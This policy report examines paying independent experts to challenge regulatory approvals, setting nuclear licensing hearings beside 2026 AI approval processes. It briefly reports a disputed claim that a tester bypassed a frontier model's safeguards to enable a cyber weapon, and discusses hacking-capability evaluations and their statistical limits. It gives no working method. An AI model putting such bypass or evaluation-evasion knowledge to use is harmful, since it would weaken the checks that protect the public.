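# Paying for independent technical experts in public challenges to AI approvals

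## Approval hearings, and how AI systems are approved today

Intervenor funding is when someone other than a challenger pays for the experts or lawyers who contest a regulator's decision. A company that asks for permission to run something hazardous pays its own engineers out of the project's budget, and the regulator pays its reviewers out of fees or taxes. A residents' association, an environmental group or a small town that disputes the application usually has to find both an expert and the money. People in North America have argued since the 1970s over whether to help these challengers, mostly in disputes about nuclear plants, electricity prices, insurance rates and pollution. Governments have now begun to decide, often informally, whether companies may release particular AI systems, and few people outside those companies can judge such decisions without help.

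### Who takes part in a hearing

Suppose a company, the applicant, wants to build a reactor beside a river. The regulator's engineers, known as the agency staff, read the application, send the company questions and write up their view of whether the design meets the rules. A group of downstream residents thinks the company has underestimated the worst flood. If the regulator admits them as a party, the group becomes a public intervenor, meaning a person, group or local government that represents a public interest rather than a commercial one. The group's specific claim about the flood estimate is called a contention. In the contested hearing that follows, the parties present their evidence on floods to a presiding officer, who decides the point. The agency staff often appear as a party too, and by then they have usually finished their review and have a position to defend.

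The group first needs standing, which is the right to bring a particular dispute. In US federal courts, standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling could put right, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Agencies may apply looser tests, but most want to know how the decision affects the person objecting. People who live near a reactor can answer that easily. Harmful behavior by an AI model, however, could affect almost anyone, and courts are least willing to hear plaintiffs whose injury everyone shares.

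No country appears to approve AI systems through hearings like those held for nuclear reactors, so claims about how such hearings would go for AI rest on analogy with other fields. Instead, there is a scattered set of approvals, permits and complaint procedures, which differ widely in whether an outsider can object, who would hear the objection and how much of the evidence the objector would see.

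### US federal approval of frontier models in 2026

The US government spent much of 2026 deciding when companies could release frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time), without a statute written for the purpose. The formal starting point is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed the security agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

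Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a person who believed that the agencies had misjudged a model or skipped the review could not use the order to sue.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter barring all foreign nationals from the company's two most capable systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein reasoned that the department had probably used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that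 it now needs an export licence for some item or transaction. Such a letter takes effect at once, and the department does not have to give notice or invite comment. The law firm Mayer Brown confirmed that reading in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

The dispute that followed was largely technical. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow technique, which turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models shared. An independent engineer with access to the model and the test records could probably have determined which account was closer to the truth,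 but the procedure did not provide for one.

It also gave such an engineer very little to read. The government published neither the order nor the reasons for it, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and it usually keeps such letters private. Bloomberg printed the order's text on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries but applied it to foreign nationals in general, and had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

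Export-control law rules out most of the usual ways to challenge an approval. The statute, as published on the federal government's govinfo site, exempts export-control functions, with two exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, agency hearings and judicial review. That act is the general law on how US agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The Freedom of Information Act still applies, but a neighbouring section of the export-control statute makes licence applications and related information confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them serves the national interest. A challenger can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers under the statute or breached the Constitution, but these are mainly legal arguments, to which an expert on model safety has little to contribute.

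One outsider did sue: Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting tools for attorneys on Anthropic's models and has some Canadian developers working from Canada. It filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked a judge to set the directive aside and called the harm to its business existential. Anthropic was not a party. Within a week, there was little left to challenge. Commerce had already allowed release to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, it withdrew the licence requirement altogether, according to Cyber Security News in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

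Legion's case is encouraging for commercial customers but offers little help to anyone else. Legion claimed standing on the ground that the government had *restricted* a model on which its income depended. A group that thinks the government has allowed the release of a dangerous model has no lost income to cite. It also has to challenge a failure to act, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes a commentator who asked during the dispute who outside the labs has standing to bring such suits. Under present law, there may be almost nobody who wants more caution and has standing to sue for it.

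The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, two weeks after the Anthropic letter, involved no published legal instrument. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a green light for a broad launch. This was an approval in the ordinary sense, but the government published no application or statement of reasons that an outsider could have answered, and a court probably would not treat a request and a green light as a decision it can review.

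The framework that the June order called for was ready by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). US companies' open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). A coalition of groups from left and right asked for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the unknowns. As long as the framework is secret, experts cannot use it to show at a hearing that a model fails its standards.

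#### Voluntary framework or licence?

The administration describes all this as voluntary, and the text of its order supports that description. OpenAI's Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship, before release. He called the process productive and stressed that it was not mandatory. "But we of course did it", he told Axios, in a remark that NDTV Profit repeated in *OpenAI Astra*.

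Critics call this licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, makes their case most fully. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one, because the government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have the model. On this view, the letter to Anthropic was a warning to every other developer, and OpenAI's compliance two weeks later shows that the warning worked.

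The inference about OpenAI's motives rests on timing, since the company has not said that it feared a similar letter. Still, Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and made clear that he had planned an open one, which suggests he did not choose the limits freely. The critics' description of June seems more accurate, but their case is weaker for the autumn. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document in which they promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), read the accord as a turn away from the June approach and towards what the president called "self-policing".

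Whether the review is called voluntary or a licence makes less difference to a would-be challenger than one might expect. If it is voluntary, the government has approved nothing and there is no decision to contest. If it is a licence, it has no docket, published test or presiding officer. Money for experts would solve neither problem, because intervenor funding requires a proceeding in which to intervene.

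This had not changed by early December 2026. The administration met the accord's signatories on 3 December and announced target dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives these as 31 December for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for the first meeting of an independent board committee. None of these steps gives a member of the public a role. The closest thing to public participation is a promise that the new Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body that Trump announced on 4 October, will talk to consumers and public interest groups, among others, while it prepares a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

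Meanwhile, the public record has become thinner. In a reactor case, an intervenor with no money can still read the agency staff's review and look for flaws. The closest federal counterpart for AI is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with a budget of $10 million a year. It has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

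### Driverless vehicles in California

California's permits for driverless taxis are the closest thing in the United States to a public approval of an AI system. A company needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether its cars may drive on public roads without a human at the wheel, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The company applies to the commission by filing an advice letter, a written request that the commissioners can grant by resolution without an evidentiary hearing. Anyone may file a protest and argue that the matter needs a formal hearing, but protesters have no right to one.

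San Francisco used this route in 2023. Cruise and Waymo had asked to charge fares for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours, and from January the city's transport agencies filed protests. The agencies described cars that stopped in traffic, blocked buses and got in the way of fire crews. They asked the commission to collect more data before expanding the service, and then to expand it in steps. Much of the city's evidence came from emergency calls, reports by city staff and posts on social media, because the companies held the vehicle records and the state did not require them to report every unplanned stop. On 10 August, after hours of public comment, the commission approved both requests three to one.

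On 2 October a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, including by not showing officials the full video when they first met. Cruise disputed that account of the meeting, and later paid $112,500 to settle the utilities commission's case over what it had failed to disclose. If a regulator with power over the permit had trouble getting a complete recording of one crash, a protester with no power to demand documents would hardly have done better. The crash does not prove that a hearing in August would have gone differently, since it had not yet happened.

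The same commission runs one of the best-known programmes for paying challengers' experts and lawyers, but on a plain reading of the law it could not have paid for a study of stalled robotaxis. Section 1801.3 of the Public Utilities Code applies California's intervenor compensation law to formal proceedings that involve electric, gas, water and telephone utilities, and a robotaxi company is a passenger carrier. The law also excludes local governments as claimants, apart from a narrow exception, so San Francisco would have been ineligible for that reason too. The city could draw on its own transport agency and legal department, but a disability group or neighbourhood association that wanted to question the companies' safety figures would have had to pay an analyst itself.

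### Complaints under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes it easy to complain but gives complainants little role in what follows. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The complainant need not show any personal injury, so the problem of standing, a major obstacle in American law, hardly arises. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. The complainant does not become a party and cannot question the company's engineers. The Act itself gives no right to see the technical file, and its confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and source code.

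There is often no approval to contest. For most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, the provider assesses its own system against the requirements and declares that it complies. Independent bodies check only some categories beforehand. A complaint therefore normally arrives after the product is on the market, and the complainant has to work out from the outside what the provider's assessment got wrong.

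The European Commission's AI Office is the main supervisor of the general-purpose models that matter most here. Article 89 of the AI Act gives a specific right of complaint only to downstream providers, meaning companies that build their own systems on someone else's model. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for believing that the model's provider broke them. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that poses a systemic risk. A civil-society group can write to the AI Office, as anyone can, but the Act does not give it the same right of complaint. The Act also has no equivalent of its own to the rule in EU data protection law that lets a person who complains to a data protection authority go to court if the authority fails to deal with the complaint.

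Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation when certain high-risk systems have played a role in a decision with serious effects on that person, such as a refused loan. It does not give the person a right to challenge the system itself, because the explanation covers only that decision and not whether the system should have been on sale.

### Licensing proposals

Proposals to license frontier AI in the United States go back to 2023. That May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above some threshold of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licences for the deployment, and possibly the development, of the most capable models, along with safety standards and outside scrutiny. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework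 under which an independent oversight body would license developers and audit applicants. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead require developers to put advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and bar them from deploying systems that had not gone through it.

None of these proposals gives a third party the right to a hearing on an application. They involve outsiders as auditors or evaluators and, in the 2023 Senate framework, as people who could sue after suffering harm. The omission is understandable, since the proposals focused on whether there should be a licence at all, and details such as hearing rights usually come later. But nuclear law shows that hearing rights are more than a minor detail, because the licensing statute itself created them.

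The proposals of 2026 follow the same pattern. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should have the power to block a model if third-party assessment showed that it posed unacceptable risks, and asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October includes independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She would also let people challenge decisions influenced by AI in areas such as employment, health care and credit, but this right would cover the use of a system, not its release. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any government action that restricts a model, which would help a developer or a customer in Legion's position but would do little for someone who thinks an approval was too lenient.

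Congress may well write AI legislation in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, to add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The reported changes concern incident reports, audits and the fate of state laws, with no mention of a right for outsiders to contest a release.

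### Data-centre permits

Outsiders already contest AI data centres in formal hearings. A large data centre may need an air permit for its generators, rights to cooling water, local planning consent and an electricity supply that a utility commission must examine. Neighbours and environmental groups know these procedures well. In 2025, opponents of the gas turbines at an xAI data centre in Memphis fought the county health department's air permit. Objectors in these cases need specialists in air pollution, groundwater or electricity rates, and such specialists have long experience as witnesses. But the permits do not depend on what the AI system does. A group could force the company to fit better filters, and the agency would still have no authority to consider whether a model trained there was safe to release.

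## How a licensing hearing puts the technical burden on the challenger

The United States licenses nuclear reactors under hearing rules detailed enough to show where in a case a challenger needs an expert. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), charges the applicant hourly fees for its staff's review, and in 1976 it declined to fund intervenors.

The NRC changed much of this procedure in 2026. It published the new rule on 3 November, and the rule applies to proceedings announced on or after 3 December. National Law Review (2026) calls these the most significant changes to the agency's hearing rules since 2004.

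### The burden of proof and the burden of production

At the hearing itself, the applicant has the burden of proof. If the downstream residents get a hearing on their flood contention, the company has to show that its estimate is more likely than not adequate. The residents do not have to prove that the site would flood, and they win the point if the evidence on the two sides is equally convincing.

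But the residents must first get their contention admitted. To do that, they must offer enough factual or expert support to show a genuine dispute with the application, which lawyers call a burden of production. This burden is lighter than the burden of proof, because the judges who rule on admission are not supposed to decide which side's expert is right. If the residents cannot meet it, there is no hearing on floods, and the company never has to defend its estimate against another expert. The company must still satisfy the agency staff, who review the application whether or not anyone objects.

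In a 1999 decision about the Oconee reactors in South Carolina, the NRC's commissioners recalled that some intervenors in earlier cases had known little about nuclear power and had no evidence of their own. These intervenors had tried to find a case by cross-examining other people's witnesses, which delayed hearings by months. To stop this, the NRC adopted a stricter admission rule in 1989 that requires challengers to support their claims before they get a hearing. The aim is reasonable, since every party pays for an unproductive hearing. But the rule also means that a group has to pay for much of its technical analysis before it knows whether it will get a hearing.

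### From the public notice to the contentions

A case opens when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, offering the public a chance to request a hearing. A challenger has to see the notice and decide quickly whether the application has a weakness worth contesting. That decision usually takes technical knowledge, because a reactor application can run to thousands of pages. The application is often in the NRC's online library before the notice appears, so a group that has been watching can give its expert a head start. That head start may now be shorter, because the draft of the new rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), proposed in March that the NRC publish most notices as soon as practicable after it accepts an application for review.

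Some of the documents an expert wants may not be public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026), the hearing notice for a uranium enrichment plant, came with an order on how would-be challengers could get sensitive information to prepare contentions. The commission attached a similar order to its notice for early construction work on two small reactors, Pioneer Units 1 and 2, in Covert, Michigan. Such orders have usually required a request for access within ten days of the notice, with an explanation of why the requester needs the material. A group without an expert by then will struggle to write that explanation. Some security documents also require a background check on each person who reads them.

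The challenger must then show standing, which is rarely the expensive part of a reactor case. The NRC generally presumes that people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor have enough at stake, so a group may need only a sworn statement from one local member. The presumption may not apply to a smaller facility, and the group may then need a specialist to explain how released radioactive material could reach its members' homes.

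Experts do most of their early work on the contentions. In the flood case, a hydrologist would read the chapters on the site, trace the rainfall and river data the company used, and compare its method with the NRC's requirements. She might find that the company left out the failure of an upstream dam or relied on rainfall records that end before several severe storms. She would then set out her qualifications and reasoning in a signed declaration, which a lawyer or an experienced volunteer would turn into a contention.

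The lawyer also has to check which questions are still open. If the company is using a reactor design that the NRC has already certified, most design issues are settled, and a challenger cannot normally reopen them. The challenger also cannot use the hearing to attack NRC regulations without a special waiver. A group can therefore waste money on a good structural engineer if it asks her to critique a certified design, because the hearing may not consider her critique even if it is correct.

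### The test for admission

The test is in section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's regulations. For each contention, the challenger has to provide:

1. a specific statement of the issue of law or fact;
2. a brief explanation of the basis for the contention;
3. a demonstration that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding;
4. a demonstration that the issue is material to the findings the NRC must make;
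5. a concise statement of the alleged facts or expert opinions that support the challenger's position, with references to the sources and documents on which it intends to rely;
6. enough information to show a genuine dispute with the applicant on a material issue, with references to the disputed parts of the application or, where something is missing, an explanation of what is missing and why the law requires it.

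A seventh requirement applies only to hearings held shortly before a completed reactor starts up. A contention that fails any applicable requirement is inadmissible.

The fifth item requires facts *or* expert opinions, so a petitioner does not strictly need an expert. A careful volunteer could quote a government flood study that contradicts the application. But in practice someone still has to explain why the study applies to the site and why the difference matters to safety, and few volunteers can do that convincingly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in March that petitioners routinely file signed expert declarations with their contentions, and that an expert's qualifications count when a board decides whether to admit the contentions. An expert's bare conclusion that the application is inadequate is also not enough, because NRC case law requires a reasoned explanation.

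The amount of expert work depends a good deal on the type of contention. In a contention of omission, the challenger claims that the application leaves out something the law requires, such as any analysis of the upstream dam. This can be fairly cheap to support, because the challenger mainly needs to show the requirement and the gap. In a contention of adequacy, the challenger claims that an analysis in the application is wrong, which normally takes somebody who can check the method. Omissions are also easier for the applicant to repair. If the company adds a dam analysis, the original contention becomes moot, and the residents need a new contention, probably with a hydrologist's support, to challenge the quality of that analysis.

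#### The Oconee contention

The Oconee case, in which the commissioners remarked on unprepared intervenors, also shows how a claim fails at this stage. Duke Energy had applied to run its three Oconee reactors for another 20 years. The Chattooga River Watershed Coalition, a local environmental group, opposed the renewal, arguing in part that the application was incomplete. It relied on questions that the NRC staff had sent to Duke during their review, but offered no engineer's analysis of which missing answers mattered or why.

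The licensing board, the panel of judges that hears such cases, refused to admit the contention, and the commissioners upheld the refusal in 1999. They reasoned that staff questions are a routine part of a review and do not by themselves show that an application is deficient. The challengers had to read the application, identify its deficiencies and explain why they raised a safety concern. The rule, which then had a different number, already required facts or expert opinion to support a contention.

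The coalition's approach was sensible for a group with little money, since the staff's questions were free and came from qualified engineers. But a question shows only that a reviewer wanted to know more. A specialist in ageing reactor parts could perhaps have taken one of the questions and explained what might go wrong if Duke had no good answer. Duke might still have won at a hearing, and the refusal does not show that the application was flawed, but it does mean that nobody tested the claim in front of the judges with evidence from both sides.

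A challenger cannot count on fixing such a gap later. The applicant and the staff file answers to the proposed contentions, and the challenger has a week to reply. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has said that its 2006 decision about the Palisades reactor in Michigan bars new documentary support in a reply. An expert who joins after the deadline can help defend what the group has already filed but cannot add missing support.

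NRC policy makes the challenger responsible for formulating a contention and supporting it. Licensing boards include members with technical training as well as lawyers, and they can follow a complicated argument and question an engineer closely. But even a judge who suspects a problem with the flood estimate is not supposed to fill in the missing support for a badly drafted contention.

### From disclosure to the appeal

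Once a board admits a contention, the parties must disclose relevant documents. The challenger pays its expert to read them and work out how the applicant reached its figures. In ordinary licensing hearings, the challenger cannot demand anything beyond the required disclosures, so its lawyer cannot take sworn testimony from the company's flood modeller beforehand or send him written questions. If a calculation is hard to follow on paper, the expert has to reconstruct it herself or wait for the hearing.

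The applicant can also ask for summary disposition, in which the board decides an admitted contention without a hearing, by arguing that no real factual dispute remains. The applicant supports its request with sworn statements from its engineers, and the challenger usually needs a sworn statement from its own expert to answer them. A group that could afford only one expert statement could therefore get its contention admitted and still lose it for lack of a second. The March proposal would have cut the time for an answer from 20 days to 15.

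Written testimony is normally the expert's largest task. She sets out her full analysis with the data attached, then reads and responds to the testimony of the applicant's witnesses and often the staff's. In a sample timetable that the NRC published in March for hearings on uranium enrichment plants, the first round of testimony is due 45 days after the ruling that admits the contention, and the rebuttal is due 14 days later. A group with one hydrologist needs her to write the whole rebuttal in that time, while the applicant can divide its rebuttal among several specialists.

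At an oral hearing, the judges ask most of the questions. The parties can suggest questions but need permission to cross-examine a witness directly. The intervenor's expert has to think of good questions as well as answer them, because she is probably the only person on her side who will notice when a company witness avoids a difficulty. Under the sample timetable, proposed questions are due a week after the rebuttal testimony. When the hearing ends, the lawyers draft the factual findings they want the board to adopt, and the expert checks them against the evidence. Neither the board nor the applicant pays the intervenor for any of this work, even if the contention leads to a safer plant.

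The losing side can appeal to the commissioners who head the NRC, and then to a federal court. Appeals are mainly work for lawyers. The court reviews the record the parties made at the agency and gives the NRC considerable latitude on technical questions, so a new expert report is of little use by then.

A challenger that fails at the admission stage can also lose most of its right to appeal. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that only those the NRC has admitted as parties can challenge a final licensing order in court. The dispute concerned a licence for a private nuclear waste store. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025), some of the challengers had tried to join the NRC's proceeding and failed, while others had sent in comments but never applied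 to join. Neither gave them the right to contest the licence. A group that the NRC turns away can ask a court to review the refusal, but the court then considers whether the group's contention met the admission rule, not whether the plant is safe.

### The new rule of November 2026

The new rule sorts most contested cases into three tracks, according to how complex the application is.

| Track | Typical applications | How long the NRC expects the hearing process to take |
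|---|---|---|
| Standard | New commercial reactors without an approved design; enrichment and other fuel plants | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Focused | Licence renewals and most amendments; early site permits; reactors with a certified design | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Expedited | Certain power increases; amendments that follow an approved template | Under six months |

Licence transfers, enforcement cases and a few other proceedings fall outside the tracks. Contested hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Judges now have strict deadlines for their rulings, and each hearing notice will give a "Standard Hearing Completion Date". A challenger who raises a new issue after that date has to meet the NRC's test for reopening a closed record. The issue must be significant and would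 probably have to change the outcome, and the challenger must provide sworn statements from experts or people with knowledge of the facts. A late contention therefore needs more expert support than an early one.

Supporters of the reform had a fair complaint about the old procedure. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), called it formalistic and costly, and said it had sometimes led to long litigation over issues with little effect on public safety. Shorter hearings could help a poor intervenor as well as an applicant, because the intervenor would have to retain a lawyer and an expert for months instead of years. But the savings come towards the end of a case, and a challenger needs its expert most urgently at the start. The law firm Morgan Lewis told clients in *Up & Atom* that the shorter deadlines would require more effort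 earlier in the proceeding.

#### Hearings that start before the staff have finished

Under the old rules, the evidentiary hearing generally began only after the agency staff had completed their review. By then, an intervenor's expert could read the staff's safety evaluation and environmental study, a free second technical account of the plant. Under the new rule, the hearing starts as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, estimated that it could start within weeks, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). He expected the hearing to finish no later than the staff's technical review.

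An earlier hearing may help a challenger, because the staff may be more open to criticism before they have written their conclusions. Even so, holding the hearing earlier probably favours the applicant. The challenger's expert may have to testify without the staff's analysis, and if that analysis later contains new information, the challenger has to file another contention. The March proposal would allow 30 days from the new information to do this, or 20 in the fastest cases.

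The proposal also held the staff and petitioners to different standards of readiness. If the staff decided to take part but could not yet take a final position, the hearing could wait for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasoned that a petitioner, having formulated and supported its contention, should be ready to start as soon as a board admitted it. That is partly fair, but a declaration long enough to get a contention admitted is much shorter than full testimony. A group will be ready on that day only if it has kept paying its expert while waiting for the ruling, without knowing whether there would be a hearing.

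#### The end of the staff hearing file

The rule also abolishes the hearing file, a collection of documents about the application that the staff had to give the parties. The NRC argued in March that the file was a burden to compile and of little use in the case, because it covered the entire application instead of just the admitted contentions. The requirement dated from before the agency put applications and related documents in a searchable online library. The NRC added that staff in its public document room could help people who had trouble searching.

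The loss may be slight for an experienced nuclear lawyer, but a first-time intervenor now has to work out which letters and reports are relevant and find them itself. A group may end up paying an expert for work that is partly document searching, although a patient volunteer could do much of it.

#### What the NRC dropped or left alone

Two of the March proposals would have made matters much harder for intervenors, and the NRC abandoned both. Under one, the parties would have argued over whether a contention was correct before the board had decided whether to admit it. The applicant would have answered with evidence and sworn statements, and the challenger would have had seven days to respond with its own. Pillsbury, a law firm that represents applicants and strongly supported much of the reform, warned the NRC that applicants might find the requirement unworkable in the time allowed. Applicants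 would have had 25 days to answer in most cases, so a group with one part-time expert would presumably have found seven days even harder.

The other proposal would have allowed only attorneys to represent organisations and local governments. The NRC said that non-lawyers often misunderstood the procedure and filed arguments that a board could not consider, which took time to sort out. It withdrew the proposal after public comments, so a small group can still have one of its members present the case and spend its money on an engineer.

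The final rule leaves the requirements for standing as they were and does not raise the basic standard for admitting contentions. A petitioner now also has to name the legal requirement behind each contention and state whether the contention is one of adequacy or omission. Both additions help clarity and should take a competent lawyer little time, although a volunteer may need advice on identifying the legal requirement. The test for admission is about as demanding as before, but in some cases a challenger may have less time to prepare for it.

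#### What the NRC expected the changes to cost

In March, the NRC estimated that its proposal would save $51.7 million over five years, before discounting, and cost very little to implement. This figure combines savings to the public, the nuclear industry and the government, so we cannot use it to work out how much a residents' association would save.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that the cost of filing contentions would hardly change, because petitioners already had to support them with documents and expert opinion. It expected some extra cost for expert declarations in the later answers and replies, but thought that faster resolution would offset this when a contention was admitted. That reasoning leaves out petitioners whose contentions fail, who would have paid the extra cost without any later saving. Because the NRC has dropped the early argument over the merits,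 this extra cost should largely disappear, though some of the savings the agency expected may disappear too.

### How long an expert has to read an application

The table below follows an imaginary application for a new commercial reactor without a certified design, with a notice published on 11 January 2027. It uses the day counts the NRC proposed in March for its most complex cases, without adjusting for weekends or holidays. In a real case, the hearing notice and the judges' orders would set the binding dates.

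| Step | Days after the notice | Date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| NRC publishes the hearing notice | 0 | 11 January |
| Challenger files contentions with expert support | 60 | 12 March |
| Applicant and staff file answers | 85 | 6 April |
| Challenger replies | 92 | 13 April |
| Board rules on the contentions | 127 | 18 May |
| Parties disclose documents | 147 | 7 June |
| Board decides after the hearing | 237 | 5 September |

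The testimony, the rebuttal, any oral hearing and the writing of the judges' decision would all have to fit between 18 May and the start of September. This timetable allows 110 days from admission to decision, compared with 145 in the enrichment timetable, which sets aside 45 days for testimony.

Only part of the 60 days before 12 March is available for technical work. If the residents take three weeks to find and hire a hydrologist, and their lawyer needs the final week to turn the hydrologist's analysis into contentions, the hydrologist has 32 days to read the application, check the flood data and write her declaration. Hydrologists who know nuclear siting rules and do not already work for the industry may also be busy with other clients or teaching.

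The March proposal allowed less time for simpler applications, most of which had the same 60 days under the old rules. Licence renewals and most amendments would have 45 days, which on the same assumptions would leave the expert 17. The fastest cases would have 30 days, which would leave the expert two. A group needs about as long to find a hydrologist for a small case as for a large one, even though the simpler applications are shorter and raise fewer questions.

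The group also could not count on an extension. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained in March that it had often granted extra time for ordinary reasons, such as the complexity of an application or a party's work on other cases. It proposed to reserve extensions for extraordinary events outside a party's control, such as illness or severe weather. A university hydrologist's need to mark exams in February would not qualify. Even a group that expected to be reimbursed after the hearing would have to find the money for her work by then.

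## What an expert challenge to an AI approval would need

Developers already publish claims about their AI models that a challenger could dispute if there were contested hearings on those models. But an expert who doubts a safety claim usually has to ask the developer for both the data and the model. A hydrologist can check a flood estimate more independently, by looking up public rainfall records and visiting the river.

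### The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol is below "Critical"

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, OpenAI rates Sol, the most capable version, "High" for hacking ability but below "Critical", the top level in its own risk framework. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. If a licence depended on this rating, a challenger might file a contention that OpenAI had not shown Sol to be below Critical.

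OpenAI's main evidence is an in-house test called VulnLMP, in which Sol searched widely used, hardened software, including browsers, for flaws for days at a time. Sol found promising flaws and in some cases gained partial control over what a program did, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol mostly lacked the judgement to pick the right leads and develop them.

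Two outside groups also tested the model. Irregular, a security company, found that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on current software and hardware, and none of the nine hardest. The UK government's AI Security Institute had Sol attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it in seven of ten attempts, and its predecessor in two of ten. The institute added that its test networks were much simpler and smaller than real ones.

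Both sides at a hearing could argue at length about what the failures mean. If a model fails in *n* independent attempts, the highest true success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 300 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 1%, which would be enough for an attacker who can run the model thousands of times. The approximation is poor for small numbers, but if Irregular's nine hardest challenges are treated as a random sample, an exact calculation shows that nine failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 28%. OpenAI's account of VulnLMP does not name the software or give the number of attempts, so an outsider cannot do this calculation for the test that matters most. OpenAI may have a good reason to withhold the names, since they could show attackers where to look.

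The formula also assumes that the attacker uses the same instructions and tools as the tester. Better instructions or tools might succeed where OpenAI's failed, so the challenger's expert would want to try some.

### Access, records, computing, staff and time

| What the expert needs | Why it matters for this claim | Nearest equivalent in a reactor case |
|---|---|---|
| The model with its safeguards off | To tell inability from refusal | None; the expert works from designs and calculations |
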